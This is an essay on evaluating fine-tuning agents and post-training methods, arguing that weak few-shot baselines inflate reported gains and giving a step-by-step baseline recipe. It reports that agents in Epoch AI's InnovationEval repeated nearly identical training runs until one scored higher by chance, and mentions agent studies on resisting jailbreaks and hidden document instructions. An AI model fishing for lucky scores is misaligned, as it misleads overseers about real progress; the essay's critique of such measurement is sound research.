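*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes Fastino Labs' fine-tuning agent and reports gains of 1.6 to 83.8 points over base models on eight tests. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the paper also labels the steps that helped. The agent trained Llama-3.2-3B in eleven rounds. "Format learning" raised the score from 5.3% to 61.3%, training on worked reasoning raised it to 68.6%, and combining the two best lines of work, with more data, raised it to 72.6%.

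Format learning therefore accounts for 56.0 of the 67.3 points gained, or 83%. The starting score of 5.3% also suggests a format problem, because guessing among four options would score about 25%. A few worked examples would probably have recovered a good part of those 56 points, but perhaps not all, since a model that trains on science questions to learn the format can also learn some science. Only a few-shot run on the same questions could separate the gains from format and from science.

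The headline range also mixes different kinds of starting model. The Llama runs began from a base model in the strict sense, but the Qwen3-8B runs began from the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained to answer in a chat. Other runs used GLiNER2, which labels text instead of generating it, so it can't be given an ordinary few-shot prompt. A 20-point gain means something different in each case. The agent could change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every question) as well as the data and training settings. Some of the gain may therefore come from prompting, so the fair baseline is the model before fine-tuning, given the agent's final system prompt.

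A study from Anthropic has a similar gap in a different kind of task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents fine-tune small open models to behave better, for instance to stop agreeing with users' mistakes or to ignore instructions hidden in a document. For each of ten such failures, the agents worked on three to five tests. The score on each was the closed fraction, which is the gap-closed formula with a perfect score of 1 in place of the official model's:

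closed fraction = (A − B) / (1 − B).

B was the untrained model's score, and the main text describes no prompting control. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. An obvious alternative that takes less work is a system prompt that tells the model not to give in when a user is wrong, perhaps with two or three examples. Prompting might not match any of these improvements, but without a score for it, the study supports the claim that the agents' training reduced the failures and doesn't show whether training was necessary.

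A prompting control could change these numbers sharply because of how Chen and colleagues combine the tests. They take the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, and set it to zero if the trained model fails to beat the baseline on even one test. Suppose training raises three tests from 0.4 to 0.8, which closes two-thirds of the gap on each. If a system prompt alone scores 0.6 on all three, the combined figure falls from 67% to 50%. If it scores 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the others, the combined figure falls to zero. The rule sensibly stops an agent from neglecting a test, but because of it, any comparison with prompting should report the individual fractions beside the mean.

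Their other checks are strong. They rejected methods that significantly harmed general ability, and they tried the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, and the models still improved. Those checks show the change in behaviour carries over to new questions, but a good system prompt might also achieve that.

### Comparing the agent with people

The official instruct model is a convenient stand-in for the work of human engineers, but the engineers and the agent had different jobs. Rank and colleagues point out that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours and has to produce a model that can chat, reason, write code, use several languages and behave safely. The agent gets ten hours and one test. It may lose because it had too little compute, and a win would show that it can specialise a model but not whether it could build a good general assistant.

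Agents have beaten the official version of a model in a few cases. One trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, against 84% for the official version. Another trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, against 31%. Rank and colleagues call the second result a substantial gain, but this GPQA set has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A 2-point difference could easily be chance, particularly if someone picked it from many runs.

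A fairer comparison gives people the same task and the same means. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and trained the models. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

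The budgets were still unequal. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. An equal comparison would give people as many training runs as the agents to test and revise their ideas. It would also need a definition of "equal", because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

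Another part of the study compared an agent's work with a finished commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that audit, while Anthropic had to build a model for general use, so the close result has the same weakness as an agent's win on BFCL.

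An earlier Anthropic experiment plotted a human-tuned result alongside the agents' results on a scale called "performance gap recovered", where 1.0 means that a method does as well as training on the correct labels. Nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Because the chart includes the human result, readers can see how far the agents surpassed it as well as how far they rose from the bottom of the scale.

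*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI used a harder comparison. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents hadn't seen the SDPO paper. The score is again a share of a gap, this time the gap between the strong existing method and SDPO. An agent can't raise its score much by fixing answer formats, because the starting point is already a well-trained model.

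GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times and excluded improvements that came from outside the task's rules. Claude Fable 5 made no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored higher by chance. These results are much less impressive than a tripled PostTrainBench score, but they don't contradict it, because agents can be good at running known methods and poor at inventing new ones.

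A human-designed method is a useful comparison only until it appears in the agents' training data. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model probably trained on the SDPO paper, scored highest by partly recreating SDPO. Epoch AI therefore treats its score mostly as evidence of memorization.

### Did the agent's choices matter?

A trained model can beat both the zero-shot score and the best prompt simply because SFT works, regardless of who runs it. To credit the agent's judgement, we need to compare its result with that of a fixed recipe run on the same starting model with the same hardware and hours. If the fixed recipe scores 30 and the agent scores 33, the agent's decisions added 3 points. The March leaderboard for PostTrainBench has no fixed-recipe entry, and *TrainExplorer*'s main comparison is only with other agents.

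The missing comparison with a fixed script matters because each agent's choice of training method varies so little. Lim and colleagues found that Claude Code started with full SFT 71.9% of the time, while Codex started with methods such as LoRA 89.5% of the time. The choice depended on the agent and hardly at all on the test or the model. A short script that made the same choice every time might well come close to the agents' scores. Since the script wouldn't debug or clean data, the comparison would show how much those steps improve the scores.

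Lim and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates a single decision. They copied a partly finished run and let the agent continue one copy as it liked. In the other copy, a person told the agent once to switch to a different training strategy. Both copies had the same checkpoint and remaining budget. The redirected copy did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points, so the choice of strategy matters a good deal, and the agent had been choosing badly. Their improved agent had the same weakness. It followed all 22 of its evaluator's suggestions about details such as hyperparameters and output format, but none of the 21 that would have changed the strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote a script for RL but never ran it.

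The improved agent's higher score is weaker evidence about choices than this experiment is. GPU hours were equal, but the improved agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, so total compute differed.

Atreja and colleagues simulated a deployed model whose logs of past answers contain more and more errors, and compared their agent with plain retraining on those logs. Plain retraining lowered the model's performance by up to 43 points, while the agent improved or preserved it in all seven scenarios. This is good evidence that deciding what to train on matters, but plain retraining on faulty data is easy to beat, and a script that first filtered out doubtful examples would be a better baseline. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that their agent for repairing safety failures beat non-adaptive baselines, which are methods that don't change course in response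 to results. Baselines of this kind are the right comparison for a claim about an agent's choices.

*TrainExplorer* compares its full system with versions that each lack one part. With Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8 on PostTrainBench's weighted average. It scored 32.5 without the step that picks candidate methods from research papers, and 34.2 without the rule of changing one component at a time. The way an agent searches evidently affects the score by several points. It is still unknown whether the weakest of these versions beats a fixed script. Testing that would be cheap because a script has no agent to pay for.

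## Build the few-shot baseline step by step

Gemma-3-4B scored 6.0 on GSM8K in the few-shot run for PostTrainBench. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 43.97 for the same base model on the same test. Anyone who uses 6.0 as the prompted baseline could credit an agent's training with up to 38 points that a better prompt would also have gained. Most mistakes in building a few-shot baseline lower it, which makes the training look more effective than it was, so it helps to take the steps in order and check for common mistakes at each one.

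### Step 1: Take the examples from outside the test

The examples should come from the test's training split or from a development split, which is a set of labelled questions kept aside for tuning. If a test question gets into the prompt, its answer does too, and the model can copy it. Unlike most mistakes, this one raises the baseline. An unusually high score on questions that resemble the examples is a sign of it, but searching the test set for the text of each example before running anything is quicker.

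A split named "train" can contain evaluation questions, as Rank and colleagues found in the public copy of BFCL. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on these questions by mistake, and a person picking examples for a prompt could easily include them too. If a test has no separate training questions, the examples can be handwritten or taken from a similar dataset. For HumanEval, MBPP is a natural choice because it also consists of short Python problems.

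### Step 2: Choose how many examples, and which

The customary number of examples (five for MMLU, eight for GSM8K) is a good start because it makes the result comparable with published scores. For classification, *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two examples per class. On tests that need reasoning, the examples should include the reasoning steps. Prompts with hundreds of examples, or prompts found by automated search, are a stronger baseline but aren't needed for a first one.

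Too many examples with the same answer will bias the model, but the last example can outweigh the rest. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, and it then labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. A single example can also lower accuracy. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the label it had just seen.

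Counting the model's answers reveals this fault. If a quarter of the correct answers are "B" and the model answers "B" 60% of the time, the examples are probably unbalanced or in a bad order. For open questions, the equivalent check is to count how often the model repeats an answer from the prompt. On a factual recall test, half of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, about twice as many as should have.

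### Step 3: Write the answers the way the scorer reads them

Reading the scoring script before writing the prompt shows the exact pattern it matches. Every example should end with that pattern, down to the punctuation. If the script requires a function call inside special markup, the examples need the markup too, which may be what the few-shot prompts for BFCL lacked.

An instruction that describes the answer format is a poor substitute for an example. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a prompt that instructed models to answer in the form `\boxed{ANSWER}`. Some outputs repeated `\boxed{ANSWER}` and gave no answer. A script that counts missing boxes doesn't catch this failure, because each of these outputs contains a box. A worked example with a number in the box gives the model no placeholder to copy.

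### Step 4: Try it with and without the chat template

Four short runs on development questions test the model with and without examples, each with and without the template. Comparing them separates the effect of the examples from that of the template, which PostTrainBench's single few-shot run couldn't do.

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a grid of this kind in *BOSE*, a method for evaluating base models. They varied the wording around the question rather than the chat template. One version told the model it was an expert and asked it to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. The other only labelled the parts "Problem:" and "Solution:". The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores on two sets of Chinese-language school mathematics problems.

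| Prompt | CMath | MGSM, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Expert instruction, no examples | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Expert instruction with examples | 52.5 | 3.6 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 32.5 | 16.0 |
| Plain labels with examples | 53.4 | 43.6 |

On CMath, nearly all of the improvement came from adding examples, and the wording hardly mattered once they were there. The examples were almost useless on MGSM until the wording changed. The expert version doesn't mark where one problem ends and the next begins, which could explain the 3.6. An evaluator who tried only that prompt would have concluded that few-shot prompting doesn't help this model with MGSM.

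A chat template often adds the special token that marks the start of a text, so a run without the template can omit it by accident. Some models do much worse without this token. Its absence would be one of the first things to check for when a model like Gemma-3-4B scores 6.0.

### Step 5: Set where the output ends and how to read it

Each example opens with the label "Problem:". Luan and colleagues use this label as a stop string, so generation ends as soon as the base model starts to add a question of its own. If the stop string is missing or wrong, a large share of outputs will run to the length limit.

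Outputs also hit the token limit when it is too low. The prompt with the copied placeholder allowed only 50 tokens, which leaves little room for working. If the limit cuts off a calculation, the output has no final answer even when the working is correct. This affects the hardest questions most because they need the longest working.

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so a run is repeatable. PostTrainBench's few-shot run used 0.6, where outputs vary and each question needs several samples. Either setting is defensible if the trained model is evaluated the same way. The parser, the code that extracts the answer, should also be the same for both models and should record answers it can't read separately from wrong ones.

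### Step 6: Tune on development questions, then freeze the prompt

Compare the candidate prompts on development questions, pick one, and save the prompt, parser and settings before the test run. Li and colleagues found that about 250 questions were enough to choose a good order for the examples, and that more questions added little. Choosing the prompt by its test score inflates the baseline, which shows up as a test score well above the development score.

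*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) objects to this kind of tuning. It found that prompts chosen using many labelled questions did much better than prompts chosen using only the few examples they contain, so a "five-shot" score may depend on hundreds of labels. The objection matters less here than it does for claims about learning from five examples, because the fine-tuning agent can use almost any data it finds. The report should still state how many labelled questions were used to choose the prompt.

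*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting details such as spacing, capitals and separators. Across ten random formats per task, the best and worst typically differed by 7.5 points. In one extreme case with LLaMA-2-13B, formats with the same meaning differed by 76 points. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the untrained model should get a format chosen for it, even if the trained model uses a different one.

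Newer models have the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between examples and changed nothing else. The gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 to 29 points for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no less sensitive. These gaps are between extremes, and the characters tested include some that few people would use as separators, such as a question mark. A line break, the usual choice, was among the best.

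In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method, rather than the model, causes most of this sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave instruction-tuned models 12 differently worded prompts. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts when they scored it by the probability of each option, but half a point when another language model judged its written answers. On mathematics, scores from a parser that recognized equivalent expressions varied about as little as the judge's.

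For instruction-tuned models, that is good evidence that a better scorer removes much of the problem. Even so, when people graded a sample from GPQA, only 52% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompts. For base models, a more forgiving scorer can't replace a good prompt. Luan and colleagues had a judge grade Llama-3.1-8B on Gaokao2023EN, a set of math exam questions. Even by the judge's lenient standard, the model got 4.9% right with the expert instruction and no examples, compared with 24.4% with plain labels and examples. The first prompt produced few correct answers in any form.

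Format also matters on much harder tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repair software bugs. It fixed 4.3% of them when its prompt recorded each step in JSON and 33.0% when the prompt used a mix of Markdown and XML tags.

### Step 7: Run the test with several sets and orders of examples

In 2021, the order of the examples in a prompt could determine whether a model seemed able to do a task. Zhao and colleagues raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4% by reordering the same four examples. Guessing gets 50%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found that a good order for one model could be a bad one for another model in the same family. With the same order, GPT-2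 XL scored 88.7% and the next smaller GPT-2 model scored 51.6%.

The effect is now much smaller but hasn't gone away. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, from half a billion parameters up to Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. On average, scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. On GSM8K, the figures were 1.4 and 2.2. A good order for GSM8K was only average on MATH, a harder mathematics test, so each test needs its own order.

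With a spread of this size, a single prompt can easily score two or three points above or below the average. If an agent's model beats one few-shot prompt by 3 points, a different draw of examples might have erased the lead. A reasonable plan is to freeze nine prompts (three draws of examples, each in three orders), run each on the test once, and report the average, the range, and the score of the prompt that did best on the development questions. A range of 15 points suggests a fault in one of the prompts, and its outputs are worth reading before its score is included in the average.

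### A worked example

BOSE's prompt for open questions combines plain labels, worked examples and a stop string. For the egg question from earlier, it looks like this:

```
Problem: A shelf holds 8 books. Mia fills 4 shelves and
lends out 5 books. How many books does she have left?
Solution: Let's think step by step. 4 shelves hold
4 x 8 = 32 books. 32 - 5 = 27.
The final answer is \boxed{27}

Problem: A bus has 40 seats. 26 people get on, then 9 more.
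How many seats are free?
Solution: Let's think step by step. 26 + 9 = 35 people are
on the bus. 40 - 35 = 5.
The final answer is \boxed{5}

Problem: A box holds 12 eggs. A cook buys 3 boxes and uses
7 eggs. How many eggs are left?
Solution:
```

A simple parser for numerical answers could be:

```python
import re

def read_answer(output):
    text = output.split("Problem:")[0]
    boxes = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}", text)
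    if not boxes:
        return None
    value = boxes[-1].replace(",", "").strip()
    if re.fullmatch(r"-?\d+(\.\d+)?", value):
        return float(value)
    return None
```

The first line of the function discards any follow-on question, in case the stop string failed. The function then takes the last box and returns its contents only if they are a number. A copied `\boxed{ANSWER}` or a fraction therefore comes back as `None`, which the evaluator counts as unreadable. A test with fractions needs a parser that can handle them.

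Luan and colleagues tested a prompt of this form on CMath, the primary-school word problems in the table above, using their own parser. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.6% with the expert instruction and no examples, and 53.4% with the BOSE prompt, a gain of 32.8 points without training. Almost all of the gain came from better answers. A judge model graded the same outputs at 22.7% and 53.9%, so the parser had missed only about 2 points with the first prompt and half a point with the second.

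The BOSE prompt scored highest of the four prompts in the grid for 28 of 36 model-test combinations. Most of the exceptions involved Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-72B got 61.3% on Gaokao2023EN with the expert instruction alone and 55.1% with the BOSE prompt. A zero-shot instruction therefore belongs among the candidates in step 6, even for a base model.

For multiple-choice tests, BOSE drops the letters altogether. It attaches the text of each option to the question, so that "The capital of China is" becomes one sentence ending in "Beijing" and another ending in "Shanghai", and picks the one with the lower perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

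perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p over the tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text likely. No answer can be unreadable under this method, which is its main attraction for a weak base model. But it changes the task. The model never sees the options side by side, which makes a question like "Which of these is false?" hard to pose. If the trained model has to write out a letter, comparing its score with a perplexity score mixes two tests, so both models need scoring both ways.

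Luan and colleagues checked their open-question prompt by asking whether better base models, as BOSE ranks them, become better instruct models. They compared six Llama base models with their official instruct versions, using

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1,

where n is the number of models and P is the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On CMath, τ rose from 0.47 to 0.87, meaning that 14 of the 15 pairs agreed instead of 11. On 16 of their own small models the average across tests rose only from 0.07 to 0.26, so the method predicts much less there.

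### Is the score believable?

A multiple-choice score well below chance is the clearest warning. Rank and colleagues give Qwen3-1.7B's zero-shot score on GPQA as 8.5%, when guessing would get 25%. If u is the share of unreadable answers and a is the accuracy on the readable ones,

score = (1 − u) × a.

If the readable answers were right at least 25% of the time, as guesses would be, then a score of 8.5% means at most 34% of the answers were readable (0.34 × 25% = 8.5%). The rest had no usable letter. With a few-shot prompt the same model scored 26.0%, so this problem mostly disappeared. SmolLM3-3B scored only 13.2% with its few-shot prompt, which by the same calculation means at least 47% of its answers were unreadable. That prompt needed more work before its score could serve as a baseline.

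The same problem can go unnoticed when a score is above chance, so the report should include u for every run. If 30% of the base model's answers are unreadable and 1% of the trained model's are, much of the gain may come from better formatting.

The developer's published score for the base model is another useful check. Hugging Face's model page, *SmolLM3 3B Base*, lists five-shot GSM8K scores for that model and both Qwen3 models. Here they are beside the few-shot scores from PostTrainBench.

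| Base model | PostTrainBench, few-shot | Hugging Face | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 74.1 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 | 65.9 | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | 52.9 | 67.6 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.0 | – | 44.0 |

Three of the four PostTrainBench scores look too low, by roughly 15 to 38 points. Using the lower published figure for each model would raise the average few-shot score on GSM8K from 45.0 to 62.9 and shrink GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over few-shot prompting on that test from about 25 points to about 7. The published scores come from other prompts and scorers, so PostTrainBench's setup might not have been able to reach them, but a gap this large is a reason to check the setup for a fault.

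Published scores have faults too. The two figures for Qwen3-4B differ by almost 14 points. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Google's own 4B base model 15.0% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. That is ten points below chance, too far to be bad luck. The Qwen report has 24.24% for the same model. (That is exactly 48 of 198, so it probably used the same questions.)

Finally, someone has to read fifty wrong answers picked at random. That is enough to show whether the model got the subject wrong or whether it repeated the question, stopped early, or gave a correct answer that the parser missed. A judge model can extend this check to the whole test. Hua and colleagues found that their judge closely matched the majority vote of human graders. If the judge's score is well above the parser's, the parser or the answer format needs fixing. If both scores are low and the outputs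 are gibberish, the prompt needs fixing.

### Base models on tasks with many steps

Question-and-answer pairs don't show a model how to explore a code repository, run a test and react to the result. Qin and colleagues built a protocol called ASAP to help base models work through such tasks without further training. One of the benchmarks they used was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, where the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

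ASAP presents the task as a log for the model to continue, with no chat template or system prompt. Each step has a paragraph of thinking, a command between XML tags, and the command's output. The first three steps come from a run by an instruction-tuned model on the same bug. The base model then writes the next thought and command, the software runs the command and adds the output to the log, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model submits without having edited anything, or repeats a command, it gets one hint, and the run ends if it happens again.

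The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 solved an average of 34.2% and 37.7% of the bugs across eight attempts. The post-trained versions solved 49.4% and 74.0%. Qin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the post-trained models ran in SWE-agent, ordinary software for coding agents, without the log format, the opening steps or the hints. The differences of 15 and 36 points therefore combine the effects of post-training and the protocol.

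On a sample of 100 bugs, removing only the opening steps lowered the Qwen base model's score from 33.0% to 24.0% and MiMo's from 42.0% to 28.0%. Using opening steps from a different model changed scores by at most 3 points, so which model they come from matters little.

This prefix gives the baseline too much help for judging an agent's training. It comes from the test task itself, which step 1 rules out, and a stronger model wrote it. Qin and colleagues checked that a three-step prefix didn't reveal the solution, but some longer prefixes contained parts of the correct patch. An evaluator could take the opening steps from a different bug, or give the trained model the same opening steps. The evaluator could also run the trained model both under ASAP and in its usual software to see how much of the difference comes from the protocol.

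Here, the share of runs that end without any change to the code corresponds to the unreadable share. After post-training, it fell from 34.7% to 1.6% for MiMo, but only from 22.6% to 13.0% for Qwen. Much of MiMo's improvement may therefore come from more runs changing the code at all.

Qin and colleagues also gave four base models the same SFT on 70,000 examples and tested them in SWE-agent. After this training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 37.5% of the bugs, only 3 points more than its base version had solved under ASAP. The weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 7.4% to 19.6%. The exact gains from SFT are uncertain because the before and after scores come from different protocols. But base models often produce malformed output when run directly in ordinary agent software. If the stronger model's baseline had been measured that way and come out near zero, the same SFT could have looked like a gain of more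 than 30 points.

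## Cases where a weak baseline made training look better

In 2025, several papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics reported suspiciously low scores for their starting models, and other researchers measured the models again. People ran this training, not agents, but these are the best-studied cases of the problem because so many of the papers used the same few models and the same test. The models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 series, including Qwen2.5-Math, which its developer gave extra pretraining on mathematics. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

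### Seven papers and their starting scores

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the untrained models' scores in seven widely shared papers with scores for the same models from other sources. These sources were Qwen's own releases and the standardized re-runs in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu is an author of both works. Most of the seven papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than these sources did, so it was unclear what their training had added. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the outside score for the untrained model.

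*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* summarizes an essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes that alleges faults in several papers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for being sure of its answers. Its untrained model could not follow the answer format on GSM8K, but beat the trained model once it could put its answers in a box. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its starting model zero-shot, and the trained model did not beat the official few-shot score. Three other papers sampled at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, which the essay considers too low for these models.

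Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and also with deliberately bad ones, such as coin flips, in *Spurious Rewards*, the best known of the seven papers. Another of the seven reports training a smaller model on a single example. The table also includes a case from outside the essay, Lv's experiment with partly wrong rewards, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) cover in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of faulty reward signals. All scores are for MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues did the re-run, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

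| Training | Starting model | Start in the paper | After training | Start in the re-run | Gain in the paper | Gain over the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao, correct rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Shao, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Shao, rewards for format only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
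| One training example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Lv, correct rewards | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 75.9 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 11.3 |
| Lv, 40% of questions with flipped rewards | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 72.0 | 64.6 | 67.2 | 7.4 |

Part of every gain remains when measured from the higher baseline, as researchers at Graphcore also pointed out about *Spurious Rewards*. But the low baselines both inflated the gains and hid the difference between good and bad training. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from 49.4, which is why the result drew so much attention, but 47% when measured from 64.3. In Lv's experiment, the same correction reduces the gain from flipped rewards from 95% of the gain from correct rewards to 66%. A baseline that is too low adds the same number of points to both gains, which moves their ratio towards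 1.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not re-run the trained models. If the better evaluation settings add 15 points to the untrained model, they may add 15 points to the trained one too, and then the gain is as large as originally reported. The last column of the table is right only if the trained models would score about the same under the new settings.

### How a template can destroy ability that training rebuilds

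Whether few-shot examples would strengthen the baseline depends on what held the untrained model back. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with several prompts, then trained them with RL. The prompts included the bare question, the traditional four worked examples, Qwen's own chat template, and the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL directly from a base model. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its thinking and its answer between tags. Scores were averaged over MATH-500 and four other mathematics tests.

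| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| After Liu and colleagues' RL training | 74.2 | 42.1 | 80.0 | 51.4 |

The same 7B model solves 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question and 0% when the question is put in the R1 template.

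Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with the R1 template, Qwen's template and the bare question, and repeated the training with different sets of questions. Given a suitable set, the model averaged about 40% with each of the three prompts. Because the starting scores differed, training gained about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the bare question. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the template first destroys the model's ability to solve the problems and RL then reconstructs it.

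With Qwen's template, the best results came from training only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. GSM8K contains little that would help with competition mathematics, so the training probably reinforced reasoning that the model could already do. With the R1 template, where the model had much more lost accuracy to recover, training on a narrow set of questions worked less well.

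The same paper probably contains another artificially low baseline. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.3% before RL. After further pretraining on mathematics, ending with a large set of questions and answers, it averaged 0.1%, and RL raised this to 20.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematical pretraining raises the level RL can reach, and the final score supports that conclusion. But the 0.1% is more likely to have come from the prompt, again the R1 template, than from the extra pretraining destroying the model's ability.

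The bare question was a stronger baseline than few-shot prompting here. Prompts with four worked examples scored 7 to 11 points lower on MATH-500, and on average they did worse than Qwen's template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the format closest to that data. An evaluator who assumed the few-shot score was the fair baseline would have credited the 7B model's training with an average gain of 27.6 points, but the average gain over the bare question was 13.2.

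Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran both of these models before and after training, and their results help answer the objection to the first table. The trained 7B model scored 80.0 on MATH-500 in Liu and colleagues' evaluation and 79.4 in the re-run, while the untrained one scored 50.6 with Qwen's template and 64.3 in the re-run. For the 1.5B model, the trained score went from 74.2 to 73.5 and the untrained score from 33.0 to 51.7. Better settings raised the untrained models' scores by 14 to 19 points but didn't raise the trained models' scores, presumably because training had already adapted them to the prompt. This makes the last column of the first table more believable, though it doesn't prove that the trained models in *Spurious Rewards* would behave the same way.

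### Which gains survived a standard re-run

The trained model's score can be wrong too. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, changing one evaluation setting at a time. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, changing the random seed or the temperature moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the likeliest tokens, moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points. They say evaluation software generally changes scores by 1 to 2 points, but when they compared two models on two packages, one model scored 26.6 with both, while the second scored 22.2 with one package and 17.7 with the other.

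They then re-ran published models with the same software and hardware, ten seeds for each AIME test, and decoding settings tuned for each model. The next table shows four models trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a larger model's reasoning. In the re-run, this starting model scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 and 22.3 on AIME 2025.

| Trained model | AIME 2024, as published | AIME 2024, re-run | Gain over start, 2024 | Gain over start, 2025 |
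|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

Open-RS3 lost 17 points, which erased almost all of its gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across their six tests.

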